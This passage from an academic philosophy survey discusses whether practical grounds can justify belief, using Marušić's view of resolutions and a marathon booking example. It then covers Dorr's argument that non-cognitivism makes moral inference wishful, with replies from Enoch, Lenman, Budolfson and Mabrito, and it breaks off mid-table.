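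For Marušić, practical grounds can justify a person's belief that she will quit only if her desire makes quitting reasonable and she reached the belief by working out what to do. William James thought that people could sometimes believe in God on practical grounds, but Marušić's view does not allow this, because whether God exists isn't up to anyone.

Part of the reply is convincing. A man wondering whether he will go to the park this afternoon should ask himself whether he wants to go, not reason that it is Wednesday and he always goes on Wednesdays. Similarly, the smoker can't settle whether to quit by looking up how many people relapse. But it doesn't follow that she should ignore the relapse rate once she has decided.

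Marušić admits that his view is uncomfortable here. The smoker would be inconsistent if she believed both that she will quit and that she probably won't, so he advises her not to conclude that she probably won't, even though she has the evidence for it. He applies the same reasoning to Saint Peter. Christ told Peter that he would deny Christ three times, and Peter insisted that he would not. Marušić thinks Peter was right not to believe the prediction. He suspects that some readers will think this refutes his view, and asks them to consider whether the alternatives are any better.

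The disadvantages are easier to assess when something other than the resolution depends on the belief. If the smoker relapses, her false belief may have done no harm and may even have helped her hold out longer. But if she spent money on the assumption that she would succeed, the belief may have led her to waste it.

### Booking a room for the marathon

A woman resolves to run a marathon in the spring. People like her keep such resolutions 30 per cent of the time. Her sister will visit with probability 0.9 if the woman runs, and won't visit otherwise. On the evidence, the probability of a visit is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. If the woman treats it as settled that she will run, the probability of a visit is 0.9. She can't count her resolution as further evidence that she will run, because the 30 per cent figure already applies to people who have made one.

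She can book her sister a non-refundable room now for £80, or wait until the week of the race, when she will know whether her sister is coming and the same room will cost £200. Waiting costs her, on average, £200 times the probability of a visit, so booking now is cheaper if that probability is above 0.4.

Even on Marušić's view, 0.9 may be too high, since some runners drop out through injury. Suppose that out of every hundred people who make the resolution, sixty give up training, ten get injured and thirty run. Whether she gives up is up to her, but whether she gets injured isn't. If she takes for granted only that she won't give up, she is one of the remaining forty people, of whom thirty run, so her probability of running is 0.75.

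| What she takes for granted | Probability that she runs | Probability of a visit | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the evidence | 0.30 | 0.27 | £54 | Wait |
| That she won't give up | 0.75 | 0.675 | £135 | Book |
| That she will run | 1 | 0.90 | £180 | Book |

Someone might think that she should intend to run without believing that she will, and so advise her to wait before booking the room. She should still buy shoes, follow a training plan and keep the weekend free, because she intends to run and these help make sure that she does. Booking the room is more like betting that she will run. The advice is the same if she practically accepts that she will run. She has good reason to accept this when she draws up her training schedule, but none when she decides whether to book the room, just as the builder had no reason to use her figure of 110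 thousand when her brother offered a bet.

Marušić doesn't discuss a case like this, but his view seems to favour booking. He thinks it is irrational for people to act as if they will succeed when they believe they will probably fail, and says they should hedge instead. The runner who follows his advice doesn't believe she will probably fail, so she has no reason to hedge against giving up and should use at least 0.675.

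Marušić and Schwenkler might give either answer. They say that Petra won't make hotel reservations that she can't cancel if she is worried about an airline strike. An injury, like a strike, isn't up to the person making the plans. If the runner also thinks that she may give up, they would say that her intention is weak and her belief correspondingly weak, and she should presumably wait. If she is fully resolved, she believes that she will run unless she gets injured, and can book.

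Relying on the evidence leads to a better decision about the room. If a hundred women in her position all book now, they spend £8,000, whereas if they all wait, an average of 27 will need a room and they spend £5,400. The runner might object that she is not a random member of the hundred, since she can make sure she doesn't give up, but the same is true of the sixty who do give up.

Booking might help her to keep the resolution, because she won't want to waste the money. Suppose paying for the room would raise her chance of running from 30 to 40 per cent. Booking costs £26 more on average than waiting, so it is worth doing if running the marathon, together with the likely visit, is worth more than £260 to her. This is a good reason to book, and she can act on it without believing that she will run.

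Marušić faces a further difficulty, because the sister's visit is not up to the runner. Suppose the runner's reasons for running entitle her to believe that she will run. If she may also infer that her sister will very probably come, those reasons have raised her confidence in the visit from 0.27 to 0.9, though she has learned nothing new about her sister. If she may not infer it, her belief that she will run doesn't combine with her other beliefs in the usual way, and it begins to look like practical acceptance. Marušić could allow the inference and say that anyone entitled to a belief is entitled to believe what follows from it. But many facts about other people depend on what a person does, and she could then form beliefs about all of them on practical grounds.

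## Dorr's argument that value judgments would make inference wishful

The runner's resolution at least has some connection with her sister's plans. If she sticks to it she is more likely to run, and if she runs her sister is more likely to come. In the example at the centre of Dorr's argument, a change of attitude leads someone to a new belief about something his attitude could not possibly affect. The example uses this piece of reasoning:

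- If lying is wrong, the souls of liars will be punished in the afterlife.
- Lying is wrong.
- So the souls of liars will be punished in the afterlife.

The "if" sentence is a mixed conditional, like the colleague's remark about the second bus.

### Edgar changes his mind

Dorr's story, which Hengst quotes at length, begins with Edgar already confident of the conditional. He learned it from teachers he regards as authorities on such matters. They taught him nothing about whether lying is wrong, and he is inclined to think lying is perfectly all right if you can get away with it. He has no view about what happens to liars after death, because nobody he trusts has told him and he has no evidence of his own.

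Then he reads a philosophy book, reflects on his moral commitments and comes to accept that lying is wrong. He is still confident of the conditional, so he concludes that the souls of liars will be punished. The conditional and the moral premise are his reasons for believing this, and he would stop believing it if he changed his mind about either.

Dorr thinks Edgar could have been rational throughout. Expecting the punishment before he read the book would have been unreasonable given the rest of what he accepted at the time, but what he accepts has since changed.

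Dorr describes Edgar as undecided at first about whether liars will be punished, but some retellings change this. Guan has him believe at first that they will not be, and Patterson says that it would have been incoherent for him to think that they will. The conditional doesn't settle what happens to liars if lying is all right, so Edgar could coherently have expected them to suffer for some other reason. He was undecided because he had no such reason.

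### The argument in steps

Common sense suggests that accepting the two premises can sometimes give a person reason to accept the conclusion, and Dorr argues that non-cognitivists have to deny it. Long sets out the argument in six steps, which in slightly simpler words are these:

1. Before Edgar accepted that lying is wrong, it was irrational for him to believe that liars will be punished.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, only Edgar's desire-like attitudes changed when he came to accept that lying is wrong.
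3. If the belief was irrational before, and only his desire-like attitudes changed, it was still irrational afterwards.
4. So if non-cognitivism is true, the belief was irrational afterwards.
5. The belief was not irrational afterwards.
6. So non-cognitivism is false.

Step 4 follows from the first three, and step 6 follows from steps 4 and 5, so a non-cognitivist has to reject step 1, 2, 3 or 5. Step 1 is part of the story.

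Step 2 applies the non-cognitivist account of moral judgment to Edgar. Dorr says that the philosophy book Edgar read gave him no evidence about what happens to liars in the afterlife, and no other beliefs that bear on the question. He also says that Edgar did not suddenly find it self-evident that liars are punished there. Long adds that Edgar probably also came to believe that he now thinks lying is wrong, which is an ordinary belief about himself. Long sets this belief aside as irrelevant to the afterlife, although David Enoch's reply to Dorr depends on it.

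Step 3 rests on Dorr's principle that if it was irrational for someone to believe something, only a change in her evidence or her cognitive states (beliefs and other attitudes to how things are) can make it rational. On this principle, she may revise her view of one part of the world to fit her view of the rest, as Rachel did, but not to fit her desires and feelings, as Jennifer did when she came to expect her promotion. Guan complains that Dorr gives no further argument that it is always irrational to revise beliefs to fit desires and feelings. Mark Budolfson, in *Non-cognitivism and rational inference* (2011), objects that Dorr's argument uses "evidence" in two different senses.

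Hengst points out that the principle states at most a necessary condition. If a person adopts a new belief for no reason, she is not justified in believing whatever follows from it. So cognitivists can't defend Edgar just by saying that he gained a belief about lying. They have to add that the book gave him good grounds for that belief. The case for step 5 is therefore no stronger than that assumption.

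### What Edgar's acceptance has to be

Dorr uses "accept" in the neutral sense, so Edgar's new state might be a belief, disapproval of lying or a plan not to lie. The argument needs no theory of working assumptions, and it would fail if Edgar were only assuming that lying is wrong. He might, for example, decide to treat lying as wrong for a month to see whether he gets on better with his friends. He could then combine this assumption with the conditional, as the builder combined her figure of 110 thousand with her budget, and work out that liars will be punished. But nobody would think him entitled to believe it, so step 5 would be false. Dorr's Edgar has changed his mind about lying, and on that basis he forms a settled belief that liars will be punished.

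The argument depends on what role this acceptance can play in inference. Dorr allows non-cognitivists to say that Edgar's premises imply the conclusion, meaning that it is incoherent to accept both premises while holding an attitude that is incoherent with accepting the conclusion. He denies only that they can explain how accepting the premises gives Edgar a reason to believe the conclusion.

### The Frege-Geach problem

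Non-cognitivists have spent decades trying to earn the right to say even that moral premises imply anything. The difficulty is known as the Frege-Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach, and it arises in arguments that have nothing to do with the afterlife. Guan uses a familiar example:

- If lying is wrong, then teaching your little brother to lie is wrong.
- Lying is wrong.
- So teaching your little brother to lie is wrong.

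The argument is obviously valid, but only if "lying is wrong" means the same in both premises. According to non-cognitivists, someone who asserts the second premise expresses a desire-like attitude, such as disapproval of lying. Asserting the first premise doesn't express this disapproval, and someone could accept it while thinking that lying is fine. If the meaning of "lying is wrong" consists in the disapproval it expresses, the phrase seems to change meaning between the premises. The argument would then be no better than this one: if there is a bank nearby, we can get cash; there is a bank nearby, because we are standing next to a river; so we can get cash.

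Simon Blackburn's early solution was to say that the conditional also expresses an attitude. Roughly, someone who accepts the conditional approves when people who disapprove of lying also disapprove of teaching a little brother to lie. If she disapproves of lying but doesn't disapprove of teaching her brother to lie, her attitudes clash, and this clash is meant to explain why the argument is valid. Guan reports that philosophers have criticized both this proposal and Gibbard's later one, but that non-cognitivists are still working on the problem.

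Dorr thinks his own problem would remain even if one of them succeeded, because an argument can be valid even though its premises cannot give a person reason to accept its conclusion. For instance, an argument that repeats its premise as its conclusion is valid, but the premise gives no one a reason to believe the conclusion.

Blackburn's proposal helps to show why coherence might not be enough in Edgar's case. If we extended it to the mixed conditional, Edgar would approve of people believing that liars will be punished if they disapprove of lying. Once he disapproves of lying himself, his attitudes clash unless he forms that belief. But he would be like a football fan who thinks that loyal supporters ought to believe their team will win. The fan is loyal, so his attitudes clash if he doubts the team. He can remove the clash by expecting a victory, but neither his loyalty nor the clash is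 good evidence that the team will win.

Other solutions might not have this drawback. Guan, drawing on Budolfson and Robert Mabrito, argues that a complete solution to the Frege-Geach problem would also solve Dorr's problem. That would make the Frege-Geach problem harder than it looked, since non-cognitivists would have to explain both why a person would be incoherent to reject the conclusion and why she may believe it.

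### Being committed to a conclusion and being right to believe it

Schroeder separates Dorr's problem from the Frege-Geach problem by distinguishing whether someone is committed to a conclusion from whether it is rational for them to believe it. The Frege-Geach problem is partly about commitment, since anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument is committed to its conclusion. Dorr's problem is about whether a person may meet that commitment by believing the conclusion, which is rational only in some cases.

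She should give up a premise instead if, like the person who learned that platypuses lay eggs, she has much better evidence against the conclusion than for the premises. She should also give one up if she accepted the conditional only because she was sure that its first part was false. For example, if someone says "If the moon is made of green cheese, I'm a billy goat" and then learns that the moon is made of green cheese, she should give up the conditional rather than conclude that she is a billy goat.

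Edgar is in neither position. He has no evidence against the punishment. His confidence in the conditional comes from his teachers, and it never depended on his thinking that lying is all right. We can show the difference with numbers if we suppose for the moment that cognitivism is true and that a person can have a credence that lying is wrong.

The first case is a woman whose credence that lying is wrong is only 0.02. Her credence that liars will be punished, supposing that lying is wrong, is 0.1. If the conditional "if lying is wrong, liars will be punished" means only that either lying is not wrong or liars will be punished, her credence in it is 1 − 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.982, so she might well accept it. But if she becomes certain that lying is wrong, her credence that liars will be punished and her credence in the conditional will both be only 0.1, so she should give the conditional up.

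Edgar might start with a credence of 0.3 that lying is wrong. His credence that liars will be punished is 0.9 on the supposition that lying is wrong, and 0.3 on the supposition that it is not. His overall credence that they will be punished is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, so he is almost evenly undecided. If the book makes him certain that lying is wrong, this credence rises to 0.9.

Non-cognitivists can't describe the change in quite this way, because they don't think the 0.3 measures Edgar's confidence in a claim about how things are. It might instead measure how strongly he disapproves of lying. In that case, stronger disapproval has raised his credence in the punishment from 0.48 to 0.9. Dorr objects that disapproval, however strong, should not be able to raise that credence.

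Patterson adds a distinction between having good reasons for a belief and basing the belief on them. A detective may have conclusive evidence against the butler but suspect him only because he dislikes the butler's manner. The evidence could justify his suspicion, but he doesn't base his suspicion on it. Edgar bases his belief on the conditional and the moral premise. Patterson therefore thinks that a non-cognitivist has to explain how Edgar's belief can be justified on that basis, and that finding other evidence he could have used isn't enough.

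### Schroeder's dilemma

Schroeder presents the problem as a dilemma. If the non-cognitivist says Edgar's inference is irrational, she condemns reasoning that looks perfectly good. If she says it is rational, she has to allow that people can sometimes rationally base beliefs about the world on desire-like attitudes. Schroeder notes that Dorr and his first two critics, Enoch and James Lenman, assumed that the second option was obviously unacceptable. Enoch and Lenman tried to avoid both options by arguing that whenever Edgar's inference is rational, he also has ordinary evidence for the punishment.

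Guan describes the first option as rejecting modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". This makes the option seem worse than it is, because a non-cognitivist who calls Edgar irrational can agree that his premises commit him to the conclusion and say that he ought to have given one of them up. But it is hard to say which one, because his teachers are no less trustworthy than before he opened the book, and the book may have been a good one.

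The philosopher Adam Bugeja nevertheless defends non-cognitivism by taking the first option. He argues that we have intuitive grounds for doubting that Edgar's inference could be rational. The afterlife is an awkward subject for testing intuitions, since few people have a clear idea of what would count as a good reason to believe anything about it.

The care-home manager's second bus is a better test. If she has good reason to think that the man at the depot always does the right thing and that they must not leave anyone behind, it seems sensible for her to expect the bus. But suppose she thought it was acceptable to leave a few people behind, and a philosophy book changed her mind last night. She might now wonder whether the man at the depot has read it. If she trusted him only because he seemed to share her views, she now has reason to doubt that he always does the right thing, so she should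 become less sure of the conditional instead of expecting a bus.

This gives Bugeja's position some support, since it shows how a change of moral view can undermine a mixed conditional that seemed secure. But the doubt doesn't arise if the manager has long regarded the man as a better judge of right and wrong than she is, because her change of mind then gives her no reason to trust him less. In that case, calling her irrational would be hard to defend except as a way of saving non-cognitivism.

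Schroeder suggests that the second option deserves more attention. In ordinary cases of wishful thinking, such as Jennifer's, a person wants something to be true and comes to believe it. Edgar disapproves of lying, but he needn't want liars to suffer after death, and he may find the idea horrible. Schroeder therefore warns that the phrase "wishful thinking" may be putting people off this option.

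He also points out that Edgar's belief depends on the conditional as well as the moral premise, and that it is unclear what state a non-cognitivist should take his acceptance of the conditional to be. The state must be inconsistent with combining disapproval of lying with the belief that liars will not be punished. Schroeder finds it very puzzling how any single state could conflict with a desire-like attitude and a belief in this way. Until non-cognitivists can explain what this state is, it is hard to judge how closely Edgar's reasoning resembles Jennifer's.

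Changing the name would not be enough to answer Dorr. Someone who expects rain because she dislikes her neighbour isn't thinking wishfully in the ordinary sense, since she doesn't wish for rain, but her belief is as badly founded as Jennifer's. As Schroeder says, a non-cognitivist who takes the second option needs to explain what is wrong with the bad cases and why Edgar's reasoning doesn't have the same fault.

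### Probabilities and commands

Some theories resemble non-cognitivism about ethics but avoid Dorr's problem. An expressivist about probability, for example, may hold that thinking rain is 60 per cent likely is just having a credence of 0.6 in rain. Schroeder mentions similar theories of "might" and "if". On these theories, thinking that Jack might be in Seattle is having a credence above zero that he is there, and being confident that a woman will say yes if you ask her is having a high credence that she will say yes, conditional on your asking.

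The Frege-Geach problem arises for all these theories. Someone can accept that if rain is likely, the organisers have called off the match, without having any particular credence in rain, so the expressivist has to explain what "rain is likely" means inside the conditional. Suppose she then sees a bad forecast, her credence in rain rises to 0.8, and she concludes that the organisers have called off the match. Nobody would accuse her of wishful thinking, even if her only new premise is a credence and not a full belief. Schroeder takes this as further evidence that Dorr's problem is distinct from the Frege-Geach problem.

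It also shows that Dorr can't object merely that disapproval is not a belief, since a credence of 0.8 may not be one either. Dorr's principle avoids this difficulty because it allows changes in any cognitive state, including a credence, and the speaker's credence rose in response to the forecast. A probability that someone accepts only for practical purposes is different. To get her partner to help her look, the woman who lost her keys accepted a 25 per cent chance that they were in her office. Suppose she had also believed that if the chance was that high, the cleaner had probably seen them. She could not reasonably have drawn that conclusion, because her partner's terms for helping were not evidence about her keys.

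The problem extends to some older theories that do not identify moral judgments with desires. Schroeder mentions A. J. Ayer, Rudolf Carnap, Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare, whose views were mainly about moral language. On theories of this kind, someone who says that lying is wrong might be issuing a special sort of command, or trying to influence what other people do. If Edgar's change of mind about lying consists in issuing a command against it, he doesn't base his belief about the afterlife on a desire, so "wishful" is not quite the right word. But changing one's view of the facts to fit one's own commands seems no more rational than changing it to fit one's desires. Schroeder thinks a similar problem faces any theory on which coming to accept that lying is wrong does not consist in gaining a belief or some other cognitive state.

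A command can be good evidence for someone who hears it. When a sergeant orders everyone off a bridge, a private can reasonably conclude that the bridge is mined, since sergeants usually have reasons for such orders. The sergeant can't draw the same conclusion from having given the order. He may well have good reason to think that the bridge is mined, but he would have had that reason before he gave the order.

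## Replies that find hidden evidence for the conclusion

The private learns something about the bridge from hearing the order, while the sergeant must have had his reasons before giving it. The first two replies to Dorr apply these points to Edgar. David Enoch argues in *How Noncognitivists Can Avoid Wishful Thinking* (2003) that Edgar can treat his own disapproval of lying much as the private treats the order, as evidence about something else. Lenman argues in *Noncognitivism and Wishfulness* (2003) that non-cognitivists can make good sense of many inferences like Edgar's, because the grounds for the moral premise are already evidence for the conclusion. In the remaining cases, he argues, even cognitivists should doubt the inference.

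According to both replies, whenever Edgar's inference is rational, he also has ordinary factual evidence that liars will be punished, so he isn't relying on a desire-like attitude alone. Neither reply challenges Dorr's principle about what can make a belief rational.

Replies of this kind have to cover every case in which the inference seems rational, because Dorr's problem remains if even one case is left unexplained. Schroeder notes, following Enoch, that the replies needn't explain every case in the same way. One reply might cover people who learned the conditional from experience, and another those who heard it from a teacher.

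### Edgar's disapproval as a clue

Enoch thinks that once Edgar has read the philosophy book, a second argument is available to him:

- If I disapprove of lying, the souls of liars will be punished in the afterlife.
- I disapprove of lying.
- So the souls of liars will be punished in the afterlife.

The second premise is an ordinary fact about Edgar that he can discover by introspection. It wasn't true before he read the book, so it could explain why he had no reason to expect the punishment then. The "if" premise sounds absurd, but it may mean only that Edgar's disapproval is a sign of the punishment, as a wet pavement is a sign of rain, and not that it causes the punishment.

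Enoch holds that whatever justified Edgar in accepting "if lying is wrong, liars will be punished" also justifies him in accepting this premise, the version about his disapproval. Enoch argues for this case by case, according to how Edgar came to accept the original conditional.

One of these cases relies on induction. Suppose Edgar has somehow found out what happened to the souls of thieves, traitors and bullies. He thinks that theft, betrayal and bullying are wrong, and all these people were punished. He knows of nothing wrong that went unpunished, so he concludes that everything wrong is punished, and therefore that if lying is wrong, liars will be punished. But whenever he thought that something was wrong, he could also have noticed that he disapproved of it, so he has an equally long record of punishments for things he disapproves of. From this he can conclude that everything he disapproves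 of is punished, and therefore that if he disapproves of lying, liars will be punished.

Schroeder calls this a clever idea but points out that the two records can differ. Edgar may think something is wrong without noticing that he disapproves of it, or he may be mistaken about what he disapproves of. In Schroeder's example, Edgar doesn't disapprove of viewing pornography, but a psychotherapist he trusts has convinced him that he does. Edgar also thinks that people who view it are not punished.

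| Act | Does Edgar think it is wrong? | Does he think he disapproves of it? | Does he think it is punished? | "Everything wrong is punished" | "Everything I disapprove of is punished" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Evidence for | Evidence for |
| Gossip | Yes | He hasn't noticed | Yes | Evidence for | No evidence |
| Viewing pornography | No | Yes, mistakenly | No | No evidence | Counterexample |

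Edgar thinks he has good evidence that everything wrong is punished, and a counterexample to the claim that everything he disapproves of is punished. Enoch could reply that Edgar only needs to believe that most of what he disapproves of is punished. One mistake about pornography wouldn't refute that belief, and the belief would still give him some reason to expect that liars will suffer.

Schroeder also objects that the same style of reasoning would lead Edgar to think himself infallible about morality. Whenever he judges that something is wrong, he can notice that he disapproves of it, and whenever he notices that he disapproves of something, he judges that it is wrong. It seems to follow by induction that an act is wrong if and only if he disapproves of it. Schroeder (2010), in *Does Expressivism Have Subjectivist Consequences?*, compares this with a speaker's claim that something is in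 Texas if and only if she believes it is. She can easily deny this general claim by admitting that some of her beliefs about Texas are false or that she doesn't know every town there, even though she can't sensibly say of a particular town that it is in Texas but she doesn't believe it is.

The comparison shows why this induction is worthless. A woman who tests her beliefs about Texas against her own list of Texan towns will never find a mistake, however bad her geography is. Enoch's induction is better because what happens to thieves doesn't depend on what Edgar thinks of theft. He could discover that something he disapproves of goes unpunished. So the objection shows that noticing one's own attitudes doesn't always provide inductive evidence, but it doesn't show that Edgar lacks such evidence.

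Schroeder's remaining objection to the induction is more serious. Someone who has watched a hundred eagles fly can conclude that eagles fly, but she shouldn't conclude that birds fly, because birds differ too much in how they get about. The things Edgar disapproves of may be similarly varied. Perhaps his parents taught him to disapprove of theft, betrayal and bullying, whereas he disapproves of lying because of a book. Even if everything his parents taught him to disapprove of is punished, that may be weak evidence about the things he has since learned to disapprove of by reading. And he may well think that acts are punished in the afterlife for being wrong, whatever he feels about them.

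We can see how much this matters by supposing again that cognitivism is true and using the earlier figures. Edgar's credence that lying is wrong was 0.3, and his credence that liars will be punished was 0.9 if lying is wrong and 0.3 if it is not, which gave 0.48 overall. Suppose he thinks, before opening the book, that it has a 0.8 chance of making him disapprove of lying if lying is wrong, and a 0.4 chance if it isn't, since philosophers can be persuasive when they are mistaken. Suppose too that the book's effect on him has no other bearing on the afterlife. Then his credence that liars will be punished, supposing that the book makes him disapprove of lying, should be

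(0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.30 / 0.52 ≈ 0.58.

If Edgar follows the book's arguments and becomes certain that lying is wrong, his credence in the conclusion rises to 0.9. The fact that he now disapproves of lying would justify less than a quarter of that increase. A non-cognitivist who relied on Enoch's argument would have to tell Edgar to stop at 0.58, far short of the confidence his original inference seems to allow.

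Enoch's argument can also support too much. It uses the fact that Edgar disapproves of lying, but not his grounds for disapproving. As Schroeder points out, the argument would therefore work just as well if Edgar had come to disapprove for no good reason. In that case, most people would say that Edgar isn't entitled to the conclusion.

In Dorr's story, moreover, Edgar learned the conditional from his teachers, not by induction. For such cases Enoch uses a conditional about what someone else thinks, such as "if Jack thinks that lying is wrong, the souls of liars will be punished". Schroeder thinks this part of the reply fails too, but doesn't explain why. If Jack is the teacher, one difficulty is that Edgar has to find out what Jack thinks about lying. His teachers taught him nothing about that, and his own disapproval is evidence of theirs only if he has reason to think they would have found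 the book equally convincing.

### The Decalogue argument

Lenman's reply makes use of Edgar's grounds for the moral premise, and Schroeder thinks it more promising for that reason. Lenman's clearest example concerns a man called Derek and the Decalogue, or Ten Commandments. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

1. Derek never breaks the Ten Commandments.
2. An act is wrong if and only if it breaks the Ten Commandments.
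3. So Derek never does anything wrong. (From 1 and 2)
4. So if looking at women lustfully is wrong, Derek never does it. (From 3)
5. Looking at women lustfully breaks the Ten Commandments.
6. So looking at women lustfully is wrong. (From 2 and 5)
7. So Derek never looks at women lustfully. (From 4 and 6)

Like Edgar's inference, the last step combines a mixed conditional (line 4) with a moral premise (line 6) to reach a factual conclusion. But lines 1 and 5, which are both factual, already imply that conclusion. If Derek never breaks the commandments and looking at women lustfully would break them, then he never does it, whether or not it is wrong. The moral steps are unnecessary, and they can't lead anyone to a false belief about Derek that lines 1 and 5 wouldn't have led to anyway.

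The shortcut exists because line 2 is used twice, to connect Derek's goodness to the commandments in line 3 and to connect the wrongness of lustful looking to them in line 6. Suppose instead that someone thinks Derek never does anything wrong because his friends all say so, and thinks that lustful looking is wrong because it strikes her as disrespectful. She can still infer that Derek doesn't look lustfully. But unless his friends have said something about how respectful he is, she has no purely factual argument for that conclusion.

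Lenman says every rational inference of this kind resembles the Decalogue argument, though some are more complicated. He thinks Edgar is irrational if he has no background beliefs that provide a factual route to the conclusion. In a passage Schroeder quotes, Lenman calls a case of total disconnection "irrationality by anybody's standards". He thinks the non-cognitivist can admit this without embarrassment, because a cognitivist ought to say the same. Bugeja later defended non-cognitivism in a similar way.

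Schroeder finds this claim surprising. In other subjects, people don't need a second argument before they can trust the first. If they did, they would need a third before trusting the second, and so on without end. Anyone whose evidence justifies both of Edgar's premises has evidence for his conclusion, because the premises imply it. But that evidence may support the conclusion only through the premises, and Lenman needs it to support the conclusion without relying on the thought that lying is wrong.

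This would always be possible if everyone based their moral judgments on a complete theory like line 2, which specifies in factual terms exactly which acts are wrong. They could then argue directly from the facts they used to apply the theory. Schroeder's main objection is that very few people have such a theory, and that it is even less plausible that one justifies their ordinary moral views. Intuitionists, who think that people can know some moral truths directly, deny that every justified moral view rests on facts in this way. They are cognitivists, so Lenman can't claim that everybody shares his standard.

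Schroeder guesses that Lenman was misled by the idea that morality supervenes on the facts, which means that two acts can't differ in whether they are wrong unless they differ in some factual way. If so, there must be some true statement of the form "an act is wrong if and only if it has such-and-such factual features", although it might be extremely long. But someone can be sure that such a statement exists without knowing what it is. She may be confident that it was wrong of her brother to read her diary, and that something about what he did made it wrong, without being able to say which features make an act wrong in general.

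None of this shows that Lenman's reply is false. A non-cognitivist who thinks that all justified moral views rest on a complete theory could use it to answer Dorr, but that view of moral justification is very controversial. Schroeder also thinks it unclear what non-cognitivists mean by evidence that lying is wrong, if thinking that lying is wrong isn't a belief. He compares the situation with mathematics before anyone had precisely defined a limit, when mathematicians had only a rough idea of what made a curve continuous.

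### Having evidence and using it

Even if Edgar always had factual evidence for his conclusion, he might not be using it. Patterson distinguishes having good reasons for a belief from basing the belief on them, as the example of the detective and the butler illustrated. Philosophers call the first propositional justification and the second doxastic justification. Dorr's problem concerns doxastic justification.

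Patterson says that Enoch's second argument is available to Edgar only in the sense that he could come to have it by introspection, which doesn't mean he already has it. And even if he did have it, his original reasoning would still need an explanation. His reason for thinking that liars will be punished is that lying is wrong, and he may not regard his own disapproval as part of the evidence.

Patterson presents Lenman with a dilemma. Lenman might mean that people who reason this way always base the conclusion partly on factual evidence. Patterson doubts this, because people are often unaware of what supports their beliefs. He adds that a belief based partly on facts and partly on a desire-like attitude would still be partly wishful. Alternatively, Lenman might mean only that people always have this evidence. But then a person could still base her belief on the desire-like attitude, which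 is what Dorr objected to.

Patterson seems right about evidence that a person never uses. Suppose Jennifer's boss has emailed her that she will get the promotion. If she has read the email but forgotten it, and expects the promotion only because she needs the money, her expectation is as wishful as it would be without the email. But Patterson may be too strict about beliefs that come from both evidence and desire. If she remembers the email and would expect the promotion even if she didn't want it, few people would accuse her of wishful thinking just because she also wants it.

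Lenman's reply therefore does better on this test than Enoch's, at least in the Decalogue case. Anyone who works through the argument uses lines 1 and 5, so those lines are among her grounds for believing the conclusion. If she gave up line 2 and someone asked her about Derek, she could infer the answer directly from the commandments. The same need not be true of Edgar, whose reasoning never mentions his own state of mind.

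### When the facts point the other way

In everyday life, people who draw factual conclusions from moral premises often have some hidden evidence for them. Most people agree about many moral questions, so when the care-home manager is convinced that they must not leave anyone behind, she can expect a decent man at the bus depot to agree. She might reach the same conclusion by noticing that he has always sent help when lives were at risk.

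We can change the example to remove this evidence. Suppose the manager has never met the man at the depot and knows nothing about his past. A colleague with excellent judgment has told her only that he always does the right thing, even when almost everyone disagrees with him. The question is whether to send a second bus for the last two residents, which would put the driver in some danger. Nine out of ten people in her line of work think it would be wrong to send the driver. She thinks hard about these two residents and this driver, and becomes convinced that sending the bus is right. She has no general theory about when it is right to risk one person's life for another's.

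If her conviction is a justified belief, she can reasonably conclude that the man at the depot is one of the few who would send the bus. But the hidden evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Holding an unusual opinion gives her little reason to think that a stranger shares it, and the survey of her colleagues suggests that he doesn't. She also can't infer what he will do from the facts about the residents and the driver, unless she can assume that he will judge those facts correctly, which means judging them as she does.

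Lenman and Bugeja could say that she ought to doubt her colleague's description of the man, or doubt her own conviction. With nine out of ten people against her, she should certainly have some doubt. But she may have already allowed for that and still be fairly confident, in which case a cognitivist would see nothing wrong with her expecting the bus. A non-cognitivist can't reach the same verdict by finding more facts for her to rely on. Hengst instead defends the step from a desire-like state to a factual belief, which Enoch and Lenman tried to avoid.

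## Replies that say the inference needs no extra evidence

Mark Budolfson and Robert Mabrito think that Edgar doesn't need the extra evidence that Enoch and Lenman tried to find for him. He accepts two premises that together imply liars will be punished, and if he has good reason to accept both, he may believe the conclusion, as a cognitivist would also say. Both replies assume, as Dorr was willing to grant, that non-cognitivists have solved the Frege-Geach problem, so that "lying is wrong" can be a premise in a valid argument whatever state of mind it expresses.

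### Two meanings of "evidence"

According to Guan, Budolfson takes Dorr's complaint to be that, under non-cognitivism, Edgar gets no new evidence for the punishment when he changes his mind about lying. In *Non-cognitivism and rational inference*, Budolfson argues that Dorr conflates two notions of evidence, and that the two theories agree about Edgar on either notion.

"Evidence" could mean empirical evidence, which people get by observing things or hearing from those who have. Edgar got none from the philosophy book, even if cognitivism is true, because he changed his mind by reflecting. If nobody could reasonably form a new factual belief without new empirical evidence, cognitivists would have to call Edgar irrational too.

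People can form factual beliefs without extra evidence. Suppose a woman's grandfather has told her that if 2,047 is not a prime number, her birthday present is in the shed. She works out that 2,047 is 23 times 89 and goes to the shed. She has observed nothing new, but she has good reason to expect a present there.

Alternatively, "evidence" could mean any new information, including what someone works out by thinking. In this sense the woman gained evidence, and so did Edgar if he gained a belief about lying. Budolfson replies that non-cognitivists can say this too once they have solved the Frege-Geach problem. Edgar can use his new attitude to revise what he already accepted, just as the woman used her arithmetic.

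Budolfson is right about empirical evidence, but his claim about new information is harder to accept. The woman found out something about a number, whereas it is disputed whether Edgar found out anything by coming to disapprove of lying. Guan reads Dorr's principle too narrowly, as requiring a change in a person's cognitive state towards the very belief in question, and points out that the book changed only Edgar's view of lying. But Rachel reasonably inferred that John was in his office after changing her view of whether he was in the library. If any relevant change of belief is enough, the two theories disagree about Edgar, because only cognitivists think he gained a belief that lying is wrong. Dorr still has to explain why it matters that the change was in a belief.

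### Mabrito's rival principle

Mabrito (2013) challenges Dorr's principle by comparing it with a rival, the entailment constraint. Dorr holds that a person can become justified in a belief only through a change in her cognitive states or evidence. The entailment constraint requires that she come to accept claims that entail the belief or acquire evidence that supports it.

The two principles give the same results in ordinary cases. Rachel's new belief about the library, together with what she already believed, entails that John was in his office. Jennifer's new desire gave her neither evidence that she will get the promotion nor premises that entail it. The principles give different results for an imaginary person called Christie, and for Edgar if his moral judgment is a desire-like attitude.

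| Person | Change in cognitive states or evidence? | New premises that entail the conclusion, or new evidence for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rachel | Yes | Yes |
| Jennifer | No | No |
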